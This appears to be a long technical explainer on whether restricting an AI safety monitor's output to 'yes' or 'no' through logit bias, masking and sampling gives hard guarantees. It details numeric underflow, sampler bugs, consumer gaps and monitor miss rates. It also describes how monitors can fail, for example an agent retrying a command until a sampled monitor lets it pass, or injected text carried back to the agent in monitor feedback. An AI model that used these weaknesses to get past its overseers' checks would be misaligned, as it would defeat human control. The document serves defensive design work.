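# Can restricting a monitor's output vocabulary give hard rather than probabilistic safety guarantees?

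## What is a restricted monitor, and what would a hard guarantee say?

In AI safety, a monitor is a model that reads what another AI system or a user has produced and returns a verdict on whether it is harmful. Developers often place monitors around agents, which are language models that call tools to run shell commands, edit files and send web requests. A monitor between an agent and its tools can stop an action before it takes effect. Some designers restrict such a monitor to two answers, "yes" for harmful and "no" for harmless, and then describe it as able to say only yes or no. How far that claim is guaranteed to hold depends on how the restriction is enforced and on the software between the monitor and the program that acts on its answer.

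Suppose a user asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on a shared server, builds a pattern that matches some of them and proposes a command to delete every match. A monitor receives the request and the command and must decide whether the command is harmful. This example comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the monitor Anthropic added to its coding agent. The monitor's first stage outputs a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow, and is instructed to err toward blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a second stage, which reasons at length before deciding.

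### Why designers restrict the answer

Many monitors return more than a single word. In *HARDE* (2026), a work on detecting risky agent behavior at runtime, the action monitor is prompted to return "strict JSON only" (JSON is a text format for structured data). Its reply must contain a decision to allow or block, a suspicion score, a short reason and a short instruction to the agent if the action is blocked. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the monitor labels an action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. When it blocks an action, the agent receives a brief explanation and proposes a revised action.

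Feedback like this helps the agent recover, but it also lets anything the monitor has read influence the agent's next step. If a file or web page in the agent's history contains planted instructions (a prompt injection), the monitor may copy them into its feedback, and the agent may follow them. Secrets can also leak through feedback. For example, the monitor may quote a password from the command it is explaining, and another program may write that explanation to a log.

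Free text is also hard for a program to interpret. A program that allows an action whenever the answer contains the word "no" would treat "No, the agent must not run this" as permission. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a guide for developers, warns that even careful prompting can produce malformed JSON, missing fields and inconsistent data types. A one-token answer avoids most of these problems and is fast.

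### From text to verdict

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary that usually has tens of thousands of entries. A tokenizer first splits the monitor's input (the user's request, the proposed command and the question) into tokens. OpenAI notes in its developer help that the tokens for a word depend on its capital letters and on whether a space comes before it, so "yes", "Yes" and " yes" may be different tokens. A designer who wants to permit two words therefore has to decide which tokens to allow.

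The model then computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ is its probability. The table uses a toy vocabulary of three tokens, one of which, "The", would start a full sentence the designer does not want. It compares the unrestricted model with two interventions, one that adds −100 to the logit of "The" and one that sets it to minus infinity.

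| Token | Logit | Unrestricted | −100 added to "The" | "The" set to minus infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 4 | 0.665 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| "no" | 3 | 0.245 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| "The" | 2 | 0.090 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0 |

In exact arithmetic, without rounding, the first intervention leaves a positive probability, however small, while the second reduces it to zero.

The sampler, the code that picks one token, runs next. In vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models, the sampler first sets the logit of every token outside the allowed list to minus infinity. It then excludes banned words, adds any bias the developer requested and applies penalties for repetition. If the temperature is close to zero, it picks the token with the largest logit. Otherwise it divides the logits by the temperature and draws a token at random from the resulting probabilities. A low temperature concentrates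 the probability on the tokens with the largest logits. For an answer of several tokens, the engine repeats the whole cycle, adding each chosen token to the input for the next round.

The sampler outputs a number, the position of the chosen token in the vocabulary. Other code turns that number back into text, wraps it in a response and sends it on. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) traced 4% of the bugs it classified to the handling of input and output, which includes this step. The consumer is the program that receives the verdict and acts on it. In the branch example, it either runs the deletion or holds it.

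Designers can intervene at several points along this path. Logit bias adds a finite number to chosen logits, which makes those tokens more or less likely. A mask sets the logits of all tokens outside the allowed set to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of 0 after softmax (XGrammar, *Constrained Decoding*). A grammar extends masking to longer answers. At each step, a program called a checker works out which next tokens can still lead to a valid string, and the mask removes the rest. A classifier head replaces the layer that scores every token and instead outputs one score for each class, in this case two. A strict parser is ordinary code that runs after the model has answered and accepts only the permitted strings.

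Writing "answer only yes or no" in the prompt is a weaker restriction than masking the decoder's output. In *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by their effect on the support set, the set of tokens that the decoder can emit at all. Prompting, fine-tuning and reweighting change probabilities inside that set, while a mask removes tokens from it. In their test on database queries, all 90 of a small model's queries included a nonexistent column when it could write any column name, and none did when the mask admitted only the columns in the database.

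### Hard and probabilistic guarantees

A hard guarantee is a statement that an event cannot happen, given listed assumptions about the system. For the branch monitor, it might be that the consumer receives only "yes" or "no" if the allowed set contains only the tokens for those two words, the server applies the mask to every request, the sampler never returns a token of probability zero, and no later code alters or replaces the string. A probabilistic guarantee puts an upper limit on how often an event happens, given assumptions about the inputs. An example might be that the monitor answers "no" to at most 5% of harmful actions, provided the actions it sees resemble those in a test set.

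Every hard guarantee has "if" clauses, including the strongest ones in computing. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware, and its developers have a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs take for granted: about 340 lines of assembly code on one type of processor, roughly 1,200 lines of boot code, hardware that works as its makers describe, and a few more items. It also states that even a mathematical proof cannot absolutely guarantee what happens in the physical world, where a cosmic ray can change a bit of memory. The developers consider the list an advantage because a reviewer can focus on a few specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code.

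Research on constrained decoding has begun to produce results of this form. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to prove that its checker permits exactly the next tokens that can still lead to a string the grammar allows. The theorem holds under stated conditions on the vocabulary, the grammar's components and the treatment of whitespace. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method never emits an undeclared name, on the explicit assumption that the masking engine interprets the grammar as the proof does. They tested this assumption but did not prove it.

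A hard guarantee is possible because none of these assumptions concerns the language model's judgment. *Containment Verification* (2026) presents a machine-checked proof about the boundary between an AI system and the outside world. Its trusted base, the set of components that must work for the theorem to hold, includes the boundary policy, the verification software and a small piece of connecting code, but not the AI model, its prompts or its training. Similarly, a mask on a monitor blocks a third answer whether the model is excellent, poor or compromised. The mask does not affect whether the model picks the right one of the two remaining answers, which depends on the model's weights and input.

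For such judgments, researchers rely on failure rates instead. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for computing an upper bound on the probability that an agent's actions violate a security policy. An engineer first runs each fallible tool, such as a personal-data detector, on examples with known answers and derives an upper confidence limit on its failure rate. For instance, zero failures in 1,000 independent trials give a limit of about 0.3% at 95% confidence. The method then combines the limits over all steps without assuming that errors are independent.

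One of their examples shows why the combination matters. A policy forbids an agent from sending an outside service anything that depends on a message about a certain company. A classifier gives two messages probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of being about that company. A cutoff of 0.5 for each message clears both, but the chance that at least one is about the company can be as high as 0.70, so the same cutoff on the total would block the action.

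This bound also depends on assumptions, including the demanding one that attackers cannot influence how often the tools fail. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume this and leave validating it outside the scope of their paper. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain why security engineers hesitate to accept it. A gate that correctly refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and an attacker can search for inputs that cause those failures. They argue that training a model never to do something gives a "conditional and statistical" guarantee, because it varies with the inputs and the context.

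### Four claims in one sentence

"The monitor can only say yes or no" runs together four claims that need different evidence:

1. Every token other than "yes" and "no" has probability zero.
2. The sampler never emits another token.
3. The consumer never receives another value.
4. The verdict is true.

Logit bias, as documented, does not guarantee that a token has zero probability. OpenAI describes its strongest negative setting, −100, as one that "strongly discourages" a token, and said in earlier guidance that this setting would block the token "in most cases". A mask does set the probability to zero, but separate code then draws a token from the list of probabilities, so a hard guarantee also depends on that code.

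That code can be faulty. In *Bad behavior of `.multinomial()` function?*, a thread on the forum for the neural network library PyTorch, a user masked 40 of the 50 entries in each row of a table. The test program confirmed that every masked entry had a probability of exactly 0, but when it drew samples on a graphics processor, the sampling function occasionally returned a masked entry. The user reproduced the fault on two machines with PyTorch 0.3, which is now long out of date. Version 0.4 partly fixed it.

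Even when the sampler works perfectly, the consumer can receive something other than a verdict. Anthropic's developer guide describes two ways this can happen. A response that reaches its length limit stops there, so the consumer may receive an incomplete JSON object even though every token obeyed the grammar. And when Claude refuses a request on safety grounds, the refusal message takes precedence over the required format and arrives with the status code that normally signals success. In both cases, a consumer that holds the action only on an explicit "yes" would let it through. A consumer with a fail-safe default, which treats anything unexpected as "yes", would hold it.

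The last gap is that a well-formed verdict can still be wrong, because the monitor can give either permitted answer for any action and only one is correct. Anthropic tested its two-stage monitor, then running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 52 dangerous actions that its agent had attempted in real sessions. The monitor let 17% of them pass, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion, but misjudged whether something the user said earlier amounted to consent.

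## Does a forbidden token get a probability of exactly zero?

Mathematically, a mask reduces a forbidden token's probability to exactly zero, while a logit bias leaves it above zero. In practice, a logit bias can also produce exactly zero, because computers round very small numbers to zero. Whether this happens to a particular token depends on the number format, the hardware and the model's scores for that input.

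### Finite logits never give zero

The exponential function is positive for every finite number. For example, exp(−5) is about 0.007 and exp(−100) is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Softmax divides the exponential of each token's logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, so every token with a finite logit has a positive probability.

The size of that probability depends on differences between logits. Adding the same constant to all of them multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Most software makes use of this and subtracts the largest logit, m, before exponentiating, so that no exponential grows too large to store:

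pᵢ = exp(zᵢ − m) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − m)

The top token now contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum, and no other token contributes more than that. The sum therefore lies between 1 and the vocabulary size V. For a token whose logit is g below the top (call g its gap), this gives limits on both sides:

exp(−g) / V ≤ pᵢ ≤ exp(−g)

With a gap of 100 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the probability lies between about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁹ and 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

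### How small a number a computer can store

Language models mostly compute in one of three number formats. The 32-bit format fp32 has a wide range and about seven decimal digits of precision. The 16-bit format bf16 has nearly the same range but only two or three digits. fp16, also a 16-bit format, is more precise than bf16 but has a much narrower range.

Each format has a smallest "normal" number, which it stores at full precision. Subnormal numbers are closer to zero and lose precision as they get smaller. In fp32, the smallest normal number is 2⁻¹²⁶ and the smallest subnormal is 2⁻¹⁴⁹. Anything much smaller rounds to zero, which programmers call underflow. Arithmetic on subnormals can be slow, so some processors and software settings "flush" them all to zero.

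The table converts these limits into logit gaps. A number 2⁻ᵏ corresponds to a gap of k × ln 2, or about 0.693k.

| Format | Smallest positive number | Gap | Smallest normal number | Gap with flushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 2⁻¹⁴⁹ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | about 103 | 2⁻¹²⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | about 87 |
| bf16 | 2⁻¹³³ ≈ 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | about 92 | 2⁻¹²⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | about 87 |
| fp16 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | about 17 | 2⁻¹⁴ ≈ 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 10 |

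In the toy vocabulary above, a bias of −100 left the token "The" with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. This is three times the smallest positive number that fp32 can represent, so it stays above zero in that format. It becomes zero with flushing or in either 16-bit format.

A zero caused by underflow is a weak basis for a hard guarantee. It lasts only while the token's gap stays above the threshold, and the gap changes with every input. Underflow also affects permitted answers. If a program computes its softmax in fp16 and "yes" trails "no" by 20, "yes" gets a probability of zero even though the designer allowed it. In a program that works with logarithms of probabilities, the zero may not occur at all, since the logarithm of exp(−100) is −100, which every format stores easily.

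### What a bias of −100 leaves

A designer could add −100 to the logit of every forbidden token. Adding +100 to "yes" and "no" instead has the same effect, because softmax depends only on differences between logits, and it takes two entries rather than about 100,000. The table shows a forbidden token's probability after either change, relative to that of the more likely permitted word.

| Starting position | Temperature | Final gap | Relative weight | In fp32 |
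|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the permitted word | 1 | 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | positive, but zero with flushing |
| Forbidden token 25 ahead | 1 | 75 | 2.7 × 10⁻³³ | positive |
| Level with the permitted word | 2 | 50 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | positive |
| Forbidden token 25 ahead | 2 | 37.5 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | positive |

A lead of 25 means the unrestricted model assigned the forbidden token about 70 billion times the probability of either permitted word. That could happen if the prompt makes a quite different kind of answer much more likely, such as a full sentence or a piece of code.

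The last two rows assume that the software divides by the temperature after adding the bias, as vLLM does, so a temperature of 2 halves the whole gap. If it divided first, the bias would stay at 100 and only the starting lead would shrink, so the gap in the last row would be 87.5 instead of 37.5. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* gives a temperature range of 0 to 2 and describes the bias as added to the logits "prior to sampling", which fits either order.

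At a temperature close to zero, the model always picks the token with the largest logit, so a forbidden token with a bias of −100 can appear only if its original logit was more than 100 above those of both permitted words. Some model designs cap their logits. If the cap kept every logit between −30 and 30, no two could differ by more than 60, so a bias of −100 with the temperature at zero would rule out every forbidden token, provided the software applies both settings correctly. Even without a cap, an engineer with access to a model's weights can sometimes calculate a similar limit, because the final layer multiplies a vector by the weights for each token, and many models normalize that vector first, which restricts its length. A customer who can use the model only through a company's servers cannot do this calculation.

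Banning unwanted words is also less reliable than favoring the two permitted ones. OpenAI warns in its help article that a word with a bias of −100 can still appear with different capitalization or as a sequence of other tokens. For example, a model with "maybe" banned might still produce "may" followed by "be".

Favoring the permitted words can also make the model repeat them, because the bias applies at every step. One of OpenAI's examples adds a bias of 5 to the token for "microwave", which multiplies its odds by about 150, and the article suggests a smaller value if the model repeats the word too often. With +100 on "yes" and "no", the token that ends the answer has almost no chance of being chosen. The monitor would write one verdict after another until it reached its length limit, so the designer needs to set that limit to one token.

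### What providers promise, and for which models

OpenAI's reference page describes the strongest setting more firmly than the help article does. It says that values like −100 or 100 "should result in a ban or exclusive selection" of a token, though the exact effect varies by model. According to the same page, the setting works by adding a finite number, which cannot by itself produce a probability of zero, even though a developer could reasonably read "ban" as "impossible".

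It is also unclear which current models accept logit bias. OpenAI's help article limits the parameter to "supported" models without naming them, and according to the reference page, support differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models (those that generate working before they answer). Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and its documentation for reasoning models, with tables running from o1 to GPT-5.5, lists logit bias as unsupported. The same list includes temperature and top_p, a setting that cuts off unlikely tokens.

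For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top_p and requests for token probabilities whenever reasoning is on. Developers can turn reasoning off on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The guide gives no rule for logit bias. Given Microsoft's list, a designer should probably assume that logit bias fails on a reasoning model until a test shows otherwise.

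Logit bias is more likely to be available on models that answer without reasoning. OpenAI's list of model names includes two older models of this kind, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and gives shutdown dates in July and August 2026 for three GPT-5 series chat models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user tested the parameters on the chat version of GPT-5 and found that it accepted logit bias. According to the user's code comments, the bias worked only with temperature at 0 or 1 and top_p at 1.

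This is one person's trial on one model, but it points to a risk that the official pages do not cover. A server can reject a setting with an error, which happened when another user in the thread asked a small GPT-5 model for a temperature of 0.1. It can also accept a setting without applying it, and the developer, seeing a normal response, may believe the restriction is in force. A simple test is to set a bias of −100 on a token and then ask for text that needs that token. Developers should repeat the test at the temperature they plan to use and whenever the provider changes the model.

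### Why minus infinity is different

Floating-point formats include a special value for minus infinity, and its exponential is exactly zero by definition. This does not rely on underflow, so the result is the same in fp32, bf16 and fp16. The mask overwrites the forbidden token's original score, so even a token that started 1,000 ahead of "yes" ends up with a probability of zero.

The steps after the mask also preserve this value. Minus infinity stays minus infinity after adding a finite bias, dividing by a positive temperature, or subtracting a finite maximum. Exponentiating it gives zero, and zero divided by a positive sum is still zero. In vLLM, which applies the mask before the bias, a developer who accidentally adds +100 to a masked token's logit leaves its probability at zero.

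For a forbidden token to get a probability of exactly zero, at least one permitted token must have a finite logit, and no permitted token may have a logit that is plus infinity or undefined. A program can check the model's output for these numerical errors in a line or two of code before the softmax.

People use the word "mask" loosely. vLLM's introduction to structured decoding describes an engine as applying a bias, "often via logit masks", and then as filtering out invalid tokens with a "logit bias". Both phrases refer to the same operation. Neither shows whether the code writes minus infinity or adds a finite number, so readers have to check the value itself.

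### Three ways to get the mask wrong

XGrammar, a library for constrained decoding, stores its mask as one bit per token, packed into 32-bit integers, so a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens takes 4,000 integers. Programmers can introduce errors when they write their own code to apply a mask packed this way to the logits.

**Multiplying the logits by the mask** gives each forbidden token a logit of 0, and exp(0) is 1, so the token keeps a nonzero probability. In the toy vocabulary, with logits of 4 for "yes", 3 for "no" and 2 for the forbidden "The", the multiplication reduces the probability of "The" from 9% to 1.3%. If the model had instead produced logits of −2, −3 and −4, the original probabilities would have been identical, because the differences between the logits are the same. After the multiplication, however, "The" would have the highest logit and a probability of 84%.

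A realistic vocabulary makes the error much worse. With 100,000 forbidden tokens at a logit of 0, their combined weight is 100,000, compared with about 75 for "yes" and "no" together, so the monitor would produce a permitted word about once in 1,340 attempts. The first test would reveal this, but a programmer who tried only a tiny vocabulary with positive logits could miss it.

Multiplying by the mask does work after the softmax, when the numbers are probabilities. The program then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, which in exact arithmetic gives the same result as the minus-infinity mask. This method fails if the probabilities of both permitted words have already underflowed to zero, because the program then divides zero by zero. In fp16 this can happen when a forbidden token's logit is about 17 higher than those of both permitted words.

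Programmers sometimes mask forbidden tokens with a large negative number, such as −10,000 or −1,000,000,000, instead of minus infinity, because arithmetic with infinities is awkward. As long as the permitted tokens have ordinary logits, the forbidden tokens' probabilities underflow to exactly zero. This fails if the mask removes every token by mistake. If the program sets every logit to −10,000, the softmax spreads the probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. If it adds −10,000 to every logit, the differences between logits remain, so the probabilities are the same as with no mask.

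In fp32, numbers near one billion are 64 apart, so adding −1,000,000,000 to the logits erases ordinary differences between them and leaves the even spread of probability. In fp16, the largest finite number is 65,504, so the same constant becomes minus infinity or causes an error, depending on the library.

If a mask forbids every token, every logit is minus infinity, and the softmax either subtracts minus infinity from itself or divides zero by zero. Both operations return NaN ("not a number"), the floating-point value for undefined results, so every probability becomes NaN. What happens next depends on the sampler and the consumer, since comparisons with NaN can give unexpected results.

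Small mistakes can leave the allowed set empty. The code that looks up "yes" and "no" may fail to find a single token for either word and return an empty list. vLLM also excludes banned words after it applies the allowed list, so banning both words would remove the last two tokens. If only "no" were banned, the monitor would be safe but useless, because it would answer "yes" to everything.

NaN is still the better failure because a program can detect it, whereas an even spread over the vocabulary looks like a valid distribution. Before the softmax, the software should check that at least one permitted logit is finite. If none is, a fail-safe default would return "yes" and hold the action.

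### Top-k and top-p produce zeros in the wrong places

Many samplers can also discard unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k tokens with the largest logits. Top-p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. OpenAI describes a value of 0.1 as leaving only the tokens in the top 10% of probability. Implementations usually set the discarded tokens' logits to minus infinity, which gives those tokens a probability of exactly zero.

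Top-k and top-p sampling do set some probabilities to exactly zero, but the designer does not choose which tokens get zero. In the toy vocabulary, "yes" and "no" together hold 91% of the probability, so top-k with k = 2 and top-p with p = 0.9 both remove "The". If another input raises the logit of "The" from 2 to 5, the probabilities become 0.665 for "The", 0.245 for "yes" and 0.090 for "no", and both settings keep "The" and remove "no". Someone who can write part of the monitor's input can influence this ranking.

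A designer can combine truncation with a bias. After a bias of −100 on all other tokens, "yes" and "no" normally hold almost all the probability, so top-p at 0.99 would remove the others completely. It might also remove one of the two verdicts. If the monitor gives "no" a probability of 0.995 and "yes" 0.005, only "no" remains, and the monitor never holds an action that it would otherwise have held once in 200 draws.

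Some current models let developers change these settings very little anyway. According to the Amazon Web Services page *Claude Fable 5*, developers can't set top-k for that Anthropic model. Temperature must be 1 if they set it, and top-p, if set, must be at least 0.99 but below 1.

### How often a stray token would appear

Suppose that monitors around the world return a trillion verdicts a year, or about 32,000 a second, and that 100,000 forbidden tokens each keep a probability of exp(−100). The expected number of stray tokens per year is

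10¹² × 10⁵ × 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻²⁷

At that rate, the first forbidden token would take about 3 × 10²⁶ years to appear on average, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. A memory error or a server bug would produce a wrong token long before the bias let one through, so the remaining probability is negligible in practice, although it is not zero.

The estimate assumes that the sampler draws each token at its computed probability and that every forbidden token starts level with the stronger permitted word. It is quite sensitive to the second assumption. If one forbidden token started 25 ahead on every input and a temperature of 2 halved the gap, the expected number of stray tokens would rise to about 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or one in 20,000 years. If all 100,000 forbidden tokens started 25 ahead at the same temperature, which is very unlikely for a real model, there would be about five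 a year. A designer who has to use a bias can keep the number tiny by setting the temperature to 1 or below and writing a prompt that leads the model to answer "yes" or "no".

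## Can a token with zero probability still be emitted?

In exact arithmetic, a sampler cannot pick a token with probability zero. But samplers use rounded numbers, and early versions of PyTorch's GPU sampler occasionally picked masked items. The risk depends on the sampling algorithm. An earlier fault can also give the sampler the wrong numbers, which can change a verdict without breaking the mask.

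### Searching a running sum

Inverse-transform sampling places the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the token at a random point. *FlashSampling* (Ruiz, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The software computes the softmax probabilities, adds them up in order, draws a random number u between 0 and 1, and returns the first token whose running sum is at least u.

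After masking, the running sums in the toy vocabulary are 0.731 for "yes", 1 for "no" and 1 for "The". A draw of u = 0.4 gives "yes", and u = 0.9 gives "no". "The" adds nothing to the sum, so its interval has zero length and no draw can select it.

Rounding can allow a token with zero probability to be emitted. Suppose the designer permits three tokens, "yes", "Yes" and "no", the model gives each a probability of one third, and the computer rounds each probability to three decimal places.

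| Token | Exact probability | Exact running sum | Rounded running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.333 |
| "Yes" | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.666 |
| "no" | 1/3 | 1 | 0.999 |
| "The" (masked) | 0 | 1 | 0.999 |

With u = 0.9995, the exact sums give "no", but with the rounded sums the search reaches the end of the list without finding a large enough number. If the program then returns the last position, the monitor outputs "The". Multiplying u by the final sum before the search prevents this, because the target cannot exceed the last entry.

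Real formats round more finely. Just below 1, neighboring fp32 numbers are 2⁻²⁴ apart, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If the final sum falls one step short of 1 and u can take any value up to 1, about one draw in 17 million exceeds the sum, and the search goes past the end of the list. In fp16 the step is 2⁻¹¹, so this happens in about one draw in 2,000. A similar problem occurs at the start of the list if the first token is masked and u is exactly 0, because that token's running sum of 0 already passes the test.

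A masked token in the middle of the list can also be emitted. A GPU computes the running sums by adding blocks of numbers in parallel, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. Two neighboring sums can therefore differ slightly even when the second token has probability zero. If the sum is 0.7310 after "yes" and 0.7311 after the masked token that follows, a random draw of u = 0.73105 selects the masked token.

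### The fault in PyTorch

The PyTorch thread mentioned earlier, *Bad behavior of `.multinomial()` function?*, began with a program that had to choose each of 50 actions once. The original poster set the logits of actions already taken to minus infinity but still saw repeats, and reported a relative frequency of 0.00043 "on a 100000 run". A second user confirmed that the masked probabilities were exactly 0 and saw the fault when the logits ranged from −10 to 10, but not from −1 to 1 or −100 to 100. Restoring a saved state of the random-number generator triggered the fault immediately, which suggests a bug in the code rather than failing hardware. Another reader ran the first program and saw no repeats.

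The first user did not say what 0.00043 was a fraction of. If it means 43 stray picks in 100,000 runs, the rate is about one stray pick in 15 million draws, because each run made 6,400 draws (50 for each of 128 rows). A one-step shortfall in fp32 would produce a similar rate, but nobody in the thread established the cause.

After a partial fix in version 0.4 (April 2018), PyTorch released another in version 1.0.1 (February 2019), listed in the release notes as a correction to the "detection and drawing of zero probability events". The developers explained in *multinomial: fix detection of zero probability* that the running sum does not always rise from one item to the next, so the code could not reliably recognize a zero-probability item from the sums. The corrected code checks the item's own probability.

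PyTorch's *Fix multinomial CUDA misalignment and non-deterministic behavior* changed the running sum again, moving it from fp16 to fp32 for fp16 inputs. The developers noted that the sum might still fail to rise in fp32. In that case, more than one of the GPU's parallel threads can place u within its own stretch, and the result used to depend on which thread wrote last. The sampler now keeps the highest position, so the same random number always gives the same result.

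Older versions of PyTorch could also return a zero-probability item for a reason unrelated to rounding. If a program requested three different items from a list in which only one had a positive probability, PyTorch filled the remaining places with the first item in the list. *Multinomial raise error* replaced this behavior with an error message.

Suppose again that monitors return a trillion verdicts a year. At one stray pick in 15 million, the sampler fault would produce about 67,000 forbidden tokens a year, or 430 million if 0.00043 was a rate per draw. A bias of −100 on 100,000 forbidden tokens gave an expected number of 3.7 × 10⁻²⁷ a year, which is smaller than 67,000 by a factor of about 10³¹. Replacing a strong bias with a mask therefore usually removes the smaller of the two risks and leaves the sampler fault in place.

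### Adding noise to the logits

The Gumbel-max method avoids running sums. For each token, the software draws its own random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and turns it into noise:

gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ)

Gumbel-max sampling adds independent Gumbel noise to each token's logit and picks the token with the largest total, so each token's chance of being picked is exactly its softmax probability. For example, if the only tokens are "yes" with a logit of 4 and "no" with a logit of 3, the difference between their noise values follows a logistic distribution, and the method picks "yes" with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.731.

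Here is one draw for the toy vocabulary after masking:

| Token | Logit | u | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 4 | 0.30 | −0.19 | 3.81 |
| "no" | 3 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| "The" | −∞ | 0.99 | 4.60 | −∞ |

"No" wins this draw. "The" loses despite having the most noise, because its total is still minus infinity.

The noise is infinite if u is exactly 0 or 1. At u = 1, the inner logarithm is 0 and the noise is plus infinity. A masked token's total is then minus infinity plus infinity, which is NaN. Whether the program picks that token depends on how it finds the largest total. A loop that replaces its current best only when a new total is larger skips the NaN, because every comparison with NaN is false. Since version 1.0.1, PyTorch has treated NaN as larger than any number when sorting, so sorting the totals in descending order would put the masked token first. With a bias instead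 of a mask, the forbidden token's total would be plus infinity, which would exceed the total of every token with finite noise.

This would not be rare with a large vocabulary, because every token gets its own random number. If one in 17 million of these numbers were exactly 1 and the mask covered 100,000 tokens, about one verdict in 170 would involve a NaN.

Ruiz and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping u strictly between 0 and 1. They suggest taking a random 32-bit integer r and computing (r + 1)/(2³² + 1). In fp32, however, about 128 of the 4.3 billion possible results are so close to 1 that they round to exactly 1. Capping u at the largest fp32 number below 1 prevents this.

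With that cap, the noise can only range from about −3.1 to 16.6, so the sampler can never choose a token whose logit is more than about 20 below the highest. If a bias put forbidden tokens 100 below the highest logit, this sampler would never emit them, even though their computed probabilities are above zero. This guarantee depends on the details of the random-number generator, so it is weaker than one based on a bias of minus infinity.

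PyTorch now uses a close relative of Gumbel-max for single draws, such as a language model's choice of each token. It divides each probability by a random positive number and picks the largest result. A masked token's result is always zero, so it loses to any permitted token whose result is above zero. The developers made this change for speed. PyTorch's *torch.multinomial : fast-path for replacement=False* reports that the time to draw 1,000 items from a list of 500,000 ten times fell from 3.8 seconds to 0.07 on an ordinary processor.

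### Taking the largest logit

At temperature zero, the sampler takes the largest logit, so there is no running sum that could fall short and no random number that could become infinite. The sampler cannot choose a masked token as long as at least one permitted logit is finite and none is NaN. This guarantee is much easier to check because the code only compares numbers.

Random sampling also has little benefit in a monitor. Suppose a monitor gives "yes", meaning the command should be held, a probability of 0.95 for a dangerous command. If it samples its verdict, the command passes about once in 20 attempts, and an agent that tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it through. If the monitor always picks the token with the larger logit and the input stays the same, it holds the command every time.

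### How developers test samplers

Ruiz and colleagues checked their sampler with a chi-squared test, which shows whether observed counts differ from expected ones by more than chance would explain. They drew 10 million samples from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and found no significant difference from PyTorch's sampler. A version that used a faster, less accurate logarithm failed the same kind of test, so they do not offer it.

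A test of the overall distribution can still miss a rare stray token. If one pick in 15 million is stray, 10 million masked draws would include no stray token about half the time, and a developer would need about 45 million draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A user found a later fault in the same function only by looking for repeated orderings among tens of thousands of samples. Frank, a contributor to PyTorch's forum, called such bugs "pernicious" because they do not show up in quick tests.

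The most direct check is to mask some tokens, sample many times and look for a masked token in the output. The developer phanerozoic reports running this check on *logits-processor*, a package of GPU routines for masking and sampling, and never drawing a masked token on any of five types of GPU. The tests covered fp32, fp16 and bf16, and vocabularies whose size is not a multiple of 32, where the last integer of a packed mask is only partly full. The package uses Gumbel-max for random draws and takes the largest logit at temperature zero. The package's page does not give the number of draws, so the result supports a low failure rate but not a hard guarantee.

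Other sampler faults leave the mask intact but make the draws less random. FlashInfer, a library of GPU routines for running language models, lets developers supply a separate seed (a starting value for the random-number generator) for each request in a batch. Earlier versions used the first seed for every request. This could not produce a forbidden token, but a developer using the seeds to reproduce a particular verdict could have got a different one.

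### When the sampler receives the wrong numbers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three server bugs that degraded the answers of Claude models in August and September 2025. Two of the bugs affected how the servers chose tokens.

On August 25, Anthropic's engineers misconfigured some servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare. Some users who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. A mask applied after this error would have stopped those characters in a monitor's output, but the mask would not have helped if the error had raised the score of "no" above that of "yes".

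The second bug goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. The model computed probabilities in bf16, but the compiler, the program that translates the code for the chip, moved some steps to fp32. As a result, steps run at different precisions could rank different tokens highest. For example, bf16 rounds both 0.5005 and 0.4995 to 0.5, while fp32 stores them as different numbers.

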